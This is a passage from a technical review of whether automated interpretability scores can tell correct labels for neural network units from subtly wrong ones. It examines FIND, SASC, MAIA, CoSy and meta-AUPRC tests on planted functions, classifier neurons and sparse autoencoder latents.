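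Labels made from the words a latent promotes scored 0.29, against 0.21 for labels written from its strongest inputs, but they did worse on clarity and responsiveness. A measure like this is needed for the seven latents in the hand check that seemed to be about the model's next word. For one of them, a person wrote that it anticipates a word related to applications. That label scored 55 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, which described only the input, scored 85.5 per cent.

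## Do scores find the right description of planted functions and synthetic neurons?

When a researcher writes the function that a unit computes, the correct description is known before scoring. Most tests of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. They show that scores can distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one, but they give much weaker evidence about whether scores can distinguish it from a nearly correct one. In FIND, the largest of these tests, descriptions that left out an exception to a rule scored no worse than descriptions of rules without exceptions, probably because the wrong answers offered to the scorer were too easy to rule out.

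### OpenAI's neuron puzzles

Bills and colleagues built a set of "neuron puzzles" alongside their simulation method. Each puzzle has a correct explanation, a list of false explanations, and some sentences whose token activations follow from the correct one. These activations are written into the file rather than computed by a network, and a token without a number counts as zero.

A puzzle can test an explainer, which must infer the explanation from the sentences. It can also test a score, by simulating activations on the same sentences from the correct explanation and from each false one, then checking which simulation correlates best with the written activations. How much this second test shows depends on how close the false explanations are to the true one.

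Henk Tillman built the puzzles from an idea by William Saunders, and Rajan Troll provided a human baseline, so the comparison with people is based on one person. The set is also small, with 19 puzzles by the count of Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) in *FIND*. A score that ranked the correct explanation first only 85 per cent of the time would still get all 19 right about one time in 20.

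### What FIND contains

FIND (Function Interpretation and Description) has 2,275 functions, and an explainer can run each of them on any input it chooses. A thousand take numbers and a thousand take strings of letters. The other 275 take words or names, and these "synthetic neural modules" are the closest to units in a language model:

| Type of module | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One concept ("entity") | 140 | plants and botany |
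| Either of two concepts | 60 | time and duration, or winter sports |
| Relation | 25 | country to capital |
| Relation with an exception | 50 | country to capital, but "undefined" in Asia |

All the modules run on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023. For an entity function, a prompt tells Vicuna to answer 1 if the input is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The output is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

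where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers.

Vicuna might not follow the prompt, so the researchers tested each concept's function on ten words that people had associated with the concept and ten distractors from the lists for other concepts. The associated words got an average of 0.85 and the distractors 0.08, so the functions mostly behave as intended. Some do much worse, though. Words associated with hiking got only 0.38, and words associated with proteins got 0.40. The function for linguistics gave 0.46 to words from other lists, and the one for "the relationship of an element to its class" gave them 0.71. On the relations, Vicuna's answers were correct 91.2 per cent of the time.

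These errors matter little when the wrong label is far from the right one, such as "chess" for "proteins". They matter more when the wrong label is close, because the planted label describes what Vicuna was told to do, which may differ slightly from what it does. For example, the function for road transport returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus" and 0.95 for "motorcycle", but 0.54 for "scooter" and 0.41 for "bicycle". "Motor vehicles on roads" arguably describes those outputs better than "road transport" does, so a score that ranked it higher might well be right. Most of the numeric and string functions avoid this problem because ordinary code computes them exactly.

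### The unit test and its evaluator

FIND scores descriptions of module and string functions with what Schwettmann and colleagues call a unit test. A language model, the evaluator, reads a description and three input-output pairs, then picks the pair that fits the description best. One pair comes from the function itself, and the other two are drawn at random from other functions of the same type. If the description is "maps a country to its capital", the options might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For entity functions, the options are single words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" for Greek mythology. Each function gets ten such tests, and its score is the share in which the evaluator picks the correct option, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

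To validate this, Schwettmann and colleagues gave several evaluators the correct descriptions. A perfect evaluator would score 1.

| Evaluator | Relations | Entities | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.400 | 0.390 | 0.345 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.888 | 0.955 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4 | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.900 |
| Vicuna-13B after further training | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.956 |

The researchers chose the last of these because it was accurate, free to run and would not change between versions. It was trained on 30,000 practice tests made from the correct descriptions of FIND's own string functions and modules, so some of its accuracy may come from familiarity with them. GPT-4 did nearly as well without this training, which suggests that the task is easy.

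They also had people take the same tests for 25 entity functions and 25 relations. Given the correct descriptions, people picked the true option 97.5 per cent of the time for entities and 96.8 per cent for relations. For descriptions written by GPT-4, the rank correlation between people's scores and the trained evaluator's was 0.90 for entities and 0.89 for relations.

This is good evidence that the evaluator does the task as a person would. But the people saw the same random distractors, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the task is too lenient. The test with correct descriptions measures only how often a right description passes. Neither check deliberately included slightly wrong descriptions, so neither was a test of how often those fail.

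### What the agents achieved, and how the measure changed it

Most of FIND's published results concern explainers. Schwettmann and colleagues compared an agent that chooses its own inputs, a model that only sees ten given examples (two related to the function and eight not), and an agent that starts from those examples and then experiments. These are average unit-test scores with models from 2023:

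| Model | Agent: entities | Agent: relations | Examples: entities | Examples: relations | Both: entities | Both: relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Agents working alone scored low mainly because they searched poorly. They tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids. Llama-2 often made up the function's outputs instead of running it, and its score of 0.34 on entities is what one would expect from unrelated descriptions. Intermediate scores are therefore easy to misread. If every description were either fully right or useless, GPT-4's 0.56 would mean that about a third were right.

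Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of functions adequately across all categories. This figure depends heavily on what counts as adequate. For string functions, GPT-4 wrote both a description in words and a program. The descriptions scored 0.82 on the unit test, but the programs' output matched exactly for only 23 per cent of functions. If each category is weighted by its number of functions, the overall failure rate is about 42 per cent with the unit test and 68 per cent with exact matching. Part of the gap arises because exact programs are hard to write, but Schwettmann and colleagues also attribute it to the unit test, which they say is more forgiving of vague descriptions and minor inaccuracies.

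The rule for numeric functions can also be loose, although no language model does the scoring. A program passes if its squared error, divided by the average square of the function, is below 0.1 over inputs from −128 to 128. In some functions, random values near the function's mean replace the true ones over an interval, often 5 to 20 wide. Suppose the function is $f(x) = x$ except between 0 and 20, where it stays close to 0. A program that returns $x$ everywhere has an error of about 0.002, one-fiftieth of the limit, so it passes without finding the interval, which was part of the task.

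### "Country to capital, except in Asia"

The relations with an exception come closest to a test of subtly wrong labels. For example, one function maps a country to its capital but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and a subtly wrong description of it would be "maps a country to its capital". FIND uses two inputs from the exception in each set of ten tests. In the other eight, an evaluator can easily use the description to pick out a pair like Germany → Berlin. In the remaining two, the options might be Japan → undefined, ruby → red and Nile → Africa. The description is wrong about Japan, but it doesn't apply to rubies or rivers at all, so an evaluator that has to choose one option may still pick the Japan pair.

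Let $p$ be the chance that it chooses the true pair in each of these two tests, and suppose it makes no other mistakes. The incomplete description then has an average score of $0.8 + 0.2p$ and gets a perfect score with probability $p^2$. The correct description always gets a perfect score.

| How the evaluator treats "Japan → undefined" | $p$ | Average score | Chance of a tie with the correct description |
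|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects it | 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Guesses among the three options | 0.33 | 0.87 | 11% |
| Usually accepts it as the closest | 0.8 | 0.96 | 64% |
| Always accepts it | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

In its examples, FIND counts a unit-test score above chance as a success, and the incomplete description always meets that standard. If success instead requires the correct description to score strictly higher than the incomplete one, the result depends on $p$.

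FIND's results allow a rough estimate of its size. The GPT-4 agent almost never discovered the exceptions, and it described those functions much as it described the plain versions. Yet the evaluator gave slightly higher scores to the relations with exceptions. If the average score on ordinary inputs is $A$, the average for a relation with an exception is $0.8A + 0.2p$, which is greater than $A$ only if $p$ is greater than $A$. The agent's average over all relations was 0.78, so $p$ was probably above three-quarters, and at that rate the incomplete description ties with the correct one more than half the time. This assumes that the agent described the ordinary part of the rule equally well in both groups, and the difference between their scores was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the scores didn't drop for relations with exceptions, as they should have if the evaluator penalised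 descriptions that missed the exception.

Asia contains about a quarter of the world's countries, so this is not a very subtle error. If a description missed an exception for only two or three countries, the tests would probably not include any of them unless the tester added one deliberately.

### What harder distractors would change

Suppose all three options have the same input: Japan → undefined, Japan → Tokyo and Japan → Asia. Given "country to capital", the evaluator now chooses Tokyo, and given "country to capital, except in Asia", it chooses "undefined". The incomplete description fails both tests, scores 0.8, and always scores lower than the correct one. Random selection rarely produces such a choice, because it could only do so by picking one of the other two country-to-capital functions from the 74 other relations, which happens in at most about 5 per cent of tests.

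Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more inputs from the exception, which helps less than using harder distractors. With five Asian countries in the ten tests and $p$ at 0.78, the incomplete description would average 0.89 and tie with the correct one 29 per cent of the time, down from 61 per cent. With the harder distractors as well, it would score 0.5 and never tie.

Entity functions have the same weakness. Suppose the function responds to road transport and the label is "transport". A distractor can expose the error only if it concerns transport of another kind. Of the 139 other single concepts in FIND, about seven could supply one: transport in general, air transport, rail transport, aircraft, airports, sailing and spacecraft. If the two distractors come from different concepts in that list of 139, the chance that neither comes from those seven is

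$$\frac{132}{139} \times \frac{131}{138} \approx 0.90$$

Both labels lead an evaluator to the same option in nine tests out of ten. When another form of transport appears, an evaluator with the label "transport" has to guess and is wrong about half the time. The broad label should average about 0.95 and get all ten tests right in about 60 per cent of cases, so even a perfect evaluator would rank the correct label strictly first only 40 per cent of the time. If every test had one distractor from another form of transport, the broad label would average 0.5 and get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

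Schwettmann and colleagues use this same pair of labels to argue that unit tests are more sensitive than asking a model to compare two descriptions directly. In their direct comparisons, GPT-4 classified "transportation" and "road transportation" as descriptions of the same function, and it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with an exception for South America. The argument is fair up to a point, because a tester can design unit tests to isolate a particular difference, but random distractors don't do this.

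Easy distractors also help narrow labels. For a function that responds to all transport, the label "air transport" wrongly excludes "bus". But if the other options are "chess" and "poetry", "bus" is still the closest match. In detection, where the scorer judges each word separately, it could reject all three.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* proposes a similar remedy for sparse autoencoders. It selects inactive sentences that resemble the active ones, and finds that these expose overly broad labels more effectively.

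### Scores based on text written from the label

FIND draws its true options from the function. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, instead have a model write text to fit the label, then run the function on that text. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), starts by running the function on every three-word sequence in a corpus. It takes 30 at random from the 50 with the highest outputs, and GPT-3 summarises them into five candidate labels. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes 20 sentences, half of them related to the label and half not. The score is

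$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $f$ is the function, $\text{Text}^+$ and $\text{Text}^-$ are the related and unrelated sentences, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the function's output on the corpus. A score of 2 means that related sentences raise the output by two standard deviations compared with unrelated ones. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

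Singh and colleagues tested this on 54 synthetic modules, each built around a short phrase such as "related to math". An embedding model turns the phrase and the input text into lists of numbers, which are closer together if the meanings are similar. The module's output is the distance between the two lists with a minus sign, so text about mathematics gets the highest values. The researchers judged by hand whether the chosen label was essentially equivalent to the phrase, and compared SASC with a version that leaves out the scoring step:

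| Setting | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus related to the module | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Corpus from another module's dataset | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Noise added to the outputs | 67.9% | 45.6% |

The first column measures the explainer alone. The difference between the columns measures the effect of the score, because they differ only in whether the score is used to choose among the candidates. In the first setting, scoring cut the share of wrong labels from about 25 per cent to 12. The gain was largest with noise, probably because the researchers added noise only when SASC was finding candidates, not when it was scoring them. High-scoring labels were also more likely to be correct. The results changed little when Llama 2, a smaller open model, replaced GPT-3 in either step, with accuracies of 87.0 and 85.2 per cent.

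This is some of the most direct evidence that a score can pick out a right label from plausible alternatives, since all the candidates came from the same examples. It still falls short of the ranking test because the planted phrase was not added to the candidates, so nobody knows how often it would have scored highest. Some of SASC's mistakes were near misses, such as "negative language and criticism" for a module about derogatory text. Another was "language" for a module about ungrammatical text. In these cases, the wrong label may have scored higher than a right one, or GPT-3 may never have proposed the right one.

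The formula suggests that the score will penalize labels that are too broad but not labels that are too narrow. If a label is too broad, some of the sentences written for it will fall outside the feature and lower the score. Suppose a module for sports gives an average of 2 standard deviations to sentences about football, 1 to sentences about chess, and 0 to unrelated text. If half the sentences written for "sports" are about football and half are about chess, that label scores 1.5. The label "football" scores 2, even though "sports" is correct. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only the inputs with the largest responses, and a score of this kind could reward an explainer for describing even fewer of them.

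They also used the score to compare SASC with people, on 31 units from the language model BERT that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. SASC's label scored higher for 61 per cent of the units, and its labels averaged 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human ones. But SASC had an advantage, because each of its labels was already the highest-scoring of five candidates. Nobody knows the true meanings of these units, so the comparison can't show which labels were more accurate.

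### Synthetic neurons that respond to images

MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), released in 2024, labels units in image models by running experiments on them. It can find the images that activate a unit most, and it can generate and edit images. It was built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Its developers tested it on 85 synthetic neurons. In each neuron, an object detector looks for a named concept in an image, a second model outlines it, and the detector's confidence serves as the activation. Some of these neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. This last group is useful for testing labels that omit necessary context, because the label "dog" is known to be wrong for a neuron that also requires a leash.

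The developers compared labels from MAIA, from people who could run the same experiments, and from MILAN, an older system that only captions a unit's top images. Human judges saw the planted label beside two of these labels and chose the better match:

| Comparison | First preferred |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA or human expert | 53% |
| Human expert or MILAN | 83% |

The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the comparisons that involve them cover about 21 neurons. These figures compare explainers with each other, and a label can be the better of two without being correct. In the developers' example, the planted label is "tail" and the choices are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly closer, but it is too narrow.

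To get a score that doesn't need the planted label, the developers had GPT-4 write seven image prompts that fit each proposed label and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then pooled the prompts from all three methods and chose the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator produced the pictures, and a label scored well if its fitting pictures activated the neuron much more than the others did. On the synthetic neurons, MAIA's labels again beat MILAN's and were about level with the experts'. The score therefore ranked the three methods in roughly the same order as the judges who knew the answers. This is encouraging, but it compares only averages for three methods, one of them much weaker than the others, so it doesn't show that the score picks the better label for a given neuron.

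Like SASC's score, this score also cannot detect a label that is too narrow. For the neuron that responds to a dog with a leash, the label "dog" would produce pictures of dogs running free, which do not activate the neuron, but "a poodle on a red leash" would produce only pictures that do. This makes the score a poor match for MAIA, which is known to give labels that are too narrow. Its developers describe cases where it generated one image with an unusually high activation, such as an underwater scene, then stopped experimenting and gave a label specific to that image.

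MAIA remains in use with newer models. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs it on local vision-language models to label visual concepts, with up to 25 rounds of experiments before it must answer. The figures for FIND, SASC and the synthetic neurons come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period, and current models would probably find many more of the planted descriptions. But a more capable evaluator would not fix the unit test, because "country to capital" would still fit Japan → undefined better than it fits ruby → red.

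## Do scores find the right concept for units trained to detect it?

Each output of an image classifier is trained to detect a known class, such as hummingbirds or freight cars, so a good explanation score should rate that class's name highest for that output. Almost every scoring formula does this when the wrong labels are unrelated to the right one. Most do much worse when the wrong labels include a few broader categories that contain the right one.

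### Why these units come with a label

The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each class. Training adjusts the network so that the "hummingbird" neuron has the highest output on pictures that people labelled as hummingbirds, and the class name serves as the neuron's label. The last layer of a language model similarly has one neuron for each token, and each neuron's output should be high just before its token appears.

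A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, with weights trained to predict whether a concept, such as a yellow throat, is present in the input. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers can also build units that detect concepts into the network itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a model that first predicts a list of concepts specified by people, then uses only those predictions to reach its final answer.

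Such labels exist only for units that have a training target. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses output neurons to test a labeling method, but notes that this test can't assess labels for the layer just before the output.

### How true the labels are

What a unit detects may differ from what it was trained to detect. The simplest reason is that units make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a bottleneck model that got 96.75 per cent of its concept labels right, and a set of linear probes that got 89.76 per cent right. These figures somewhat overstate how well the units detect their concepts, because some of the concepts appear in only about 5 per cent of the images. For those concepts, a unit that always answered no would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

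Units can also rely on things that often appear with the concept. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, and image classifiers consistently labeled them "hummingbird". In one case, the picture contained a bee, but the feeder still led to the label "hummingbird". "Hummingbirds" is therefore too narrow a description of the hummingbird output neuron, and "hummingbirds and bird feeders" would be more accurate.

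The concepts in bottleneck models often come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One person per photograph recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. Most researchers use a processed version with 112 attributes, which gives every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A photograph is labelled with the colour of the bird's legs even if the legs aren't visible, so a model can get every attribute right by recognising the species.

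Saralajew and colleagues found signs that models do something like this. When they covered the relevant part of the bird, the concept outputs of one common design barely changed. They also built a model in which each concept unit received only small patches of the image, and the units for the body, wing and tail still relied on the head instead. Oikarinen and colleagues' bottleneck model probably has the same fault. It was trained with the standard code, and a model that relied only on visible evidence would have agreed with the species lists about 82 per cent of the time, well short of their model's 96.75 per cent.

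*SUB* (2025) tested bottleneck models on synthetic images of birds with one typical attribute replaced by an unusual one. The models were right about up to 96.7 per cent of attributes on ordinary photographs, but the best of them detected the new attribute only 45.7 per cent of the time. People detected it 94 per cent of the time, so the pictures were clear enough. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the same test and also measures how often a model stops detecting the attribute that was removed. Both rates are needed because a unit that never activated would score perfectly on the removed attributes.

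Bottleneck models have a further weakness if all their parts train together. A concept's activation can then also carry information about the final answer that is unrelated to the concept (*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026).

A test that treats the training target as the correct label can therefore misjudge a score. If a score ranks "hummingbirds and bird feeders" above "hummingbirds", the test records a failure, although the score may be right. The test can also record a success when the score is wrong. If the annotations and the unit both follow the species, the official label will fit the unit's activations better than it should. These errors matter little when the alternative label is clearly wrong, such as "freight car", but they matter much more when it is nearly right.

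### Scoring every unit against every label

Oikarinen and colleagues used trained units to compare the scoring formulas. They took a set $K$ of units and a set of labels that included the correct one for each unit, then scored every unit with every label. A good formula should put the correct pairs at the top of the combined list. Meta-AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve for this list, measures how close it comes:

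$$\text{meta-AUPRC} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} P_k$$

$P_k$ is the share of correct pairs among all pairs that score at least as high as unit $k$ with its correct label. It is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random scores when there are many labels.

Suppose there are three units, trained to detect dogs, cats and pets, and a formula gives these made-up scores:

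| Unit | "dog" | "cat" | "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cat unit | 0.0 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| Pet unit | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.8** |

The correct pairs are in bold. They come first, second and fifth in the combined list, so the three values of $P_k$ are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and

$$\text{meta-AUPRC} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.6}{3} \approx 0.87$$

Yet the correct label has the highest score in every row. The formula's Meta-AUPRC is below 1 only because the cat unit's scores are low overall, so two wrong pairs from other rows rank above its correct one. Meta-AUPRC is therefore stricter in this respect than checking whether each unit's correct label scores highest, and a value of 0.87 doesn't mean that the correct label did so for 87 per cent of units.

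The choice of labels matters more than their number. Adding one broad label can make the test much harder, while adding a thousand unrelated ones may make it no harder, because a wrong pair has no effect if it scores below all the correct ones. Suppose the three units are perfect detectors of dogs, cats and pets, and the formula is recall. "Pet" covers everything that activates the dog unit or the cat unit, so five of the nine pairs score 1. Only three of those five are correct, which gives a meta-AUPRC of 0.6. Without the pet unit and its label, the meta-AUPRC would be 1.

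### What the formulas achieved

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the test in ten settings. They give the number as eight in the caption of their main table, but the averages match the ten listed in the appendix. Six settings used the output neurons of classifiers for objects and places. Two used units for the CUB attributes, one with a bottleneck model and one with linear probes on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The last two used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens.

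| Formula | Average of ten settings | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| F1, IoU | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The top-ranked formulas are the ones that passed the Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests. Some of the others had an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers used the known answers to set their cut-offs for counting a unit as active. They picked the cut-off that worked best on 5 per cent of the units and then scored the remaining 95 per cent.

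The excellent language-model results come from an easy test. Each position in a text has exactly one next token, so wherever the right label applies, the other 499 are false, and none of them is a broader or narrower version of it. This is why recall can get 0.98 and 1.00 even though it can't detect a label that is too broad. Correlation with top-and-random sampling does poorly even on this test, possibly because it uses only 50 inputs per unit and its scores are noisy.

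The basic ImageNet setting is easy for the same reason, since each picture has one class. Each neuron has 999 wrong labels, and although some are close in meaning to the right one, such as another breed of dog, none applies to the same pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories as both labels and units. They also repeated this harder version using SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image, in place of the dataset's own labels.

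| Formula | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories | Same, with SigLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| F1, IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

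The second column separates good formulas from bad ones very clearly, which the first can't do. It took few near misses to produce this difference. If every label that covers a unit's whole concept ties with the correct one, a meta-AUPRC of 0.08 corresponds to about 11 such labels per unit, less than 1 per cent of the 1,399 wrong labels.

The last column is closest to ordinary practice, where a model decides which inputs a label fits. Correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.70, and the best formula reaches only 0.75. Recall improves, probably because SigLIP gives very general terms low ratings, which breaks many of the ties. With the 1,000 classes alone, correlation still gets 0.97 with SigLIP as the judge. So an imperfect judge does a lot of harm only when some of the wrong labels are nearly right.

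The CUB attributes also overlap, since the same bird may have a yellow head, a yellow crown and a yellow throat. Correlation scored 0.89 on the bottleneck model's units but only 0.47 on the linear probes. The probes are less accurate detectors, so part of the drop may come from units that respond to a neighbouring attribute as much as to the one they were trained to detect. In such cases, a low meta-AUPRC is partly due to which concept was labelled correct for the unit, not only to the explanation score.

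Correlation's average of 0.88 mostly measures how well it rejects labels that no careful explainer would propose. Only two of the ten settings deliberately included broader categories, and their results, 0.94 and 0.70, are better evidence of how well it rejects subtly wrong labels. But these figures are also pooled, and the paper doesn't report how often the right label scored higher than subtly wrong ones for the same unit.

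### CoSy and generated images

A researcher who has no annotated pictures for a label can generate some. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give the label to an image generator, usually in the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label, and make 50 pictures. They record the unit's activation on each of these and on a control set of ordinary photographs. If $b_1, \dots, b_m$ are the activations on the generated pictures and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ those on the controls, the two scores are

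$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{\sigma_a}$$

AUC is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control does, so 0.5 means the label makes no difference. MAD, the mean activation difference, has a formula close to SASC's, with $\sigma_a$ as the standard deviation of the control activations.

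Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers. They scored each neuron with its own class name and with the name of a randomly chosen class.

| Classifier | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
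| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The separation is very clean, and removing photographs of the neuron's own class from the controls hardly changed it. This confirms that the generator draws recognisable pictures and that the classifiers respond to them much as they do to photographs. But a random class out of 1,000 will seldom be close to the right one, so the check has the same limitation as the first column of the ImageNet table, where even recall was nearly perfect.

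Oikarinen and colleagues object that generated text favours labels that are too narrow, and the same objection applies to CoSy's generated pictures. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and a tenth of the control photographs contain dogs. A generated picture of a dog activates the unit more than the 90 per cent of controls without dogs do, and more than about half of the rest, so "dog" gets an AUC of 0.95. "Pug" also gets 0.95, and would score higher if pugs activated the unit slightly more than other breeds.

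Their experiments support the objection. Using dataset labels instead of generated pictures, they tested an AUC that treats the label as the truth and the activation as the prediction, as CoSy does. When they removed half of a label's positives, this score fell for only 53 per cent of units, and for only 21 per cent of the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. Combining it with the other version of AUC, which treats the activation as the truth, may help. In the setting with 400 broader categories, the two versions had meta-AUPRCs of 0.81 and 0.71, while the harmonic mean of the two scores had a meta-AUPRC of 0.90. The second version requires someone to judge the label on ordinary pictures, which is work that CoSy avoids.

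CoSy should be better at catching labels that are too broad, but only if the image generator produces varied pictures. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "pug", "ladybug" and increasingly general terms for each, up to "entity", and found that pictures for the general terms were no more varied than pictures for the specific ones. If a request for "dog" mostly produces one kind of dog, CoSy will give the label "dog" a high score for a unit that detects only that kind. They didn't compare true labels with broader ones. They describe the right breadth for a label as an open question, since "a round object" may be more useful than "a tennis ball" to someone applying a network to new kinds of image.

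They also used CoSy to rank explainers on hidden layers, where nobody knows the right labels. On the last hidden layer of a ResNet50, INVERT averaged an AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT picks its labels by maximising AUC, which gives it an advantage on that measure. On MAD, it came second to CLIP-Dissect (4.62 against 4.98). MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so its low score may understate the accuracy of some of them.

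### Matching latents to annotations, then editing the picture

Sparse autoencoder latents aren't trained to detect specified concepts, but their activations can still be compared with human annotations. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each annotated attribute, they used F1 to find the latent whose activating images best matched the images with that attribute.

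Klotz and colleagues also built small groups of latents, because a single latent often covers only part of an attribute. Their procedure picks the latent that best fits the attribute, removes the images it covers, and picks another for the images that remain. It stops when a new latent no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group reaches a set size, normally three. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. Groups matched the annotations better than single latents did. When up to 20 latents were allowed, the groups for about half of the 312 CUB attributes contained more than a handful.

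Searching a large dictionary also produces good matches by chance. An autoencoder with random weights matched the annotations increasingly well as its dictionary grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract its score from the trained autoencoder's. This corrects for chance matches but not for matches between correlated attributes. A latent that responds to wings might still match a beak attribute very well if the two usually occur on the same birds.

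They therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. An image editor changed one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one type of object from a scene. After checking, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. For each pair, a group of latents gets +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ as the average for groups matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those matched to the removed one,

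$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 edits change a solid breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. The "solid" group switches off in 50 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.40. The score is 0.95 out of a possible 2.

TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, as it should, but it disagreed with the matching score in some important cases. For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's outputs for the birds, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders tested on edited scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents. These disagreements arise because the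 annotated photographs contain too few cases where the attribute appears without its usual companions, or the companions appear without it. A bad formula doesn't explain them, since F1 passes both the Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests.

The edits are imperfect too. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Groups matched to attributes that nobody had edited still changed in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the rate for birds is high enough to make small differences in TAPAScore hard to interpret. The method also can't find a concept that the annotators never recorded, and it may reject a good match if they recorded the concept badly. For "striped breast", one of the pictures that most activated the matched latents showed a striped bird that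 the dataset had marked as not striped.

The edited pairs could also be used to compare competing labels for the same latent, though Klotz and colleagues didn't use them this way. Their paper describes a latent that matched the annotation "sports ball". The four pictures that activated it most all had to do with tennis, and one contained no visible ball. Four pictures are too few to settle whether "sports ball" or "tennis" is the better label. Removing the ball from a number of tennis scenes would help, because the latent should switch off if it detects sports balls and stay on if it detects tennis.

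## Can compiled transformers and toy models test explanation scores?

A compiled transformer gets its weights from a human-written program instead of from training. Its units compute what the program specifies, so their meaning is known, while the meaning of the hummingbird neuron is in doubt. This makes compiled transformers good for testing explanation scores, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Toy models with thousands of planted features also exist, but those features don't correspond to any text that a label could describe.

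### How Tracr turns a program into weights

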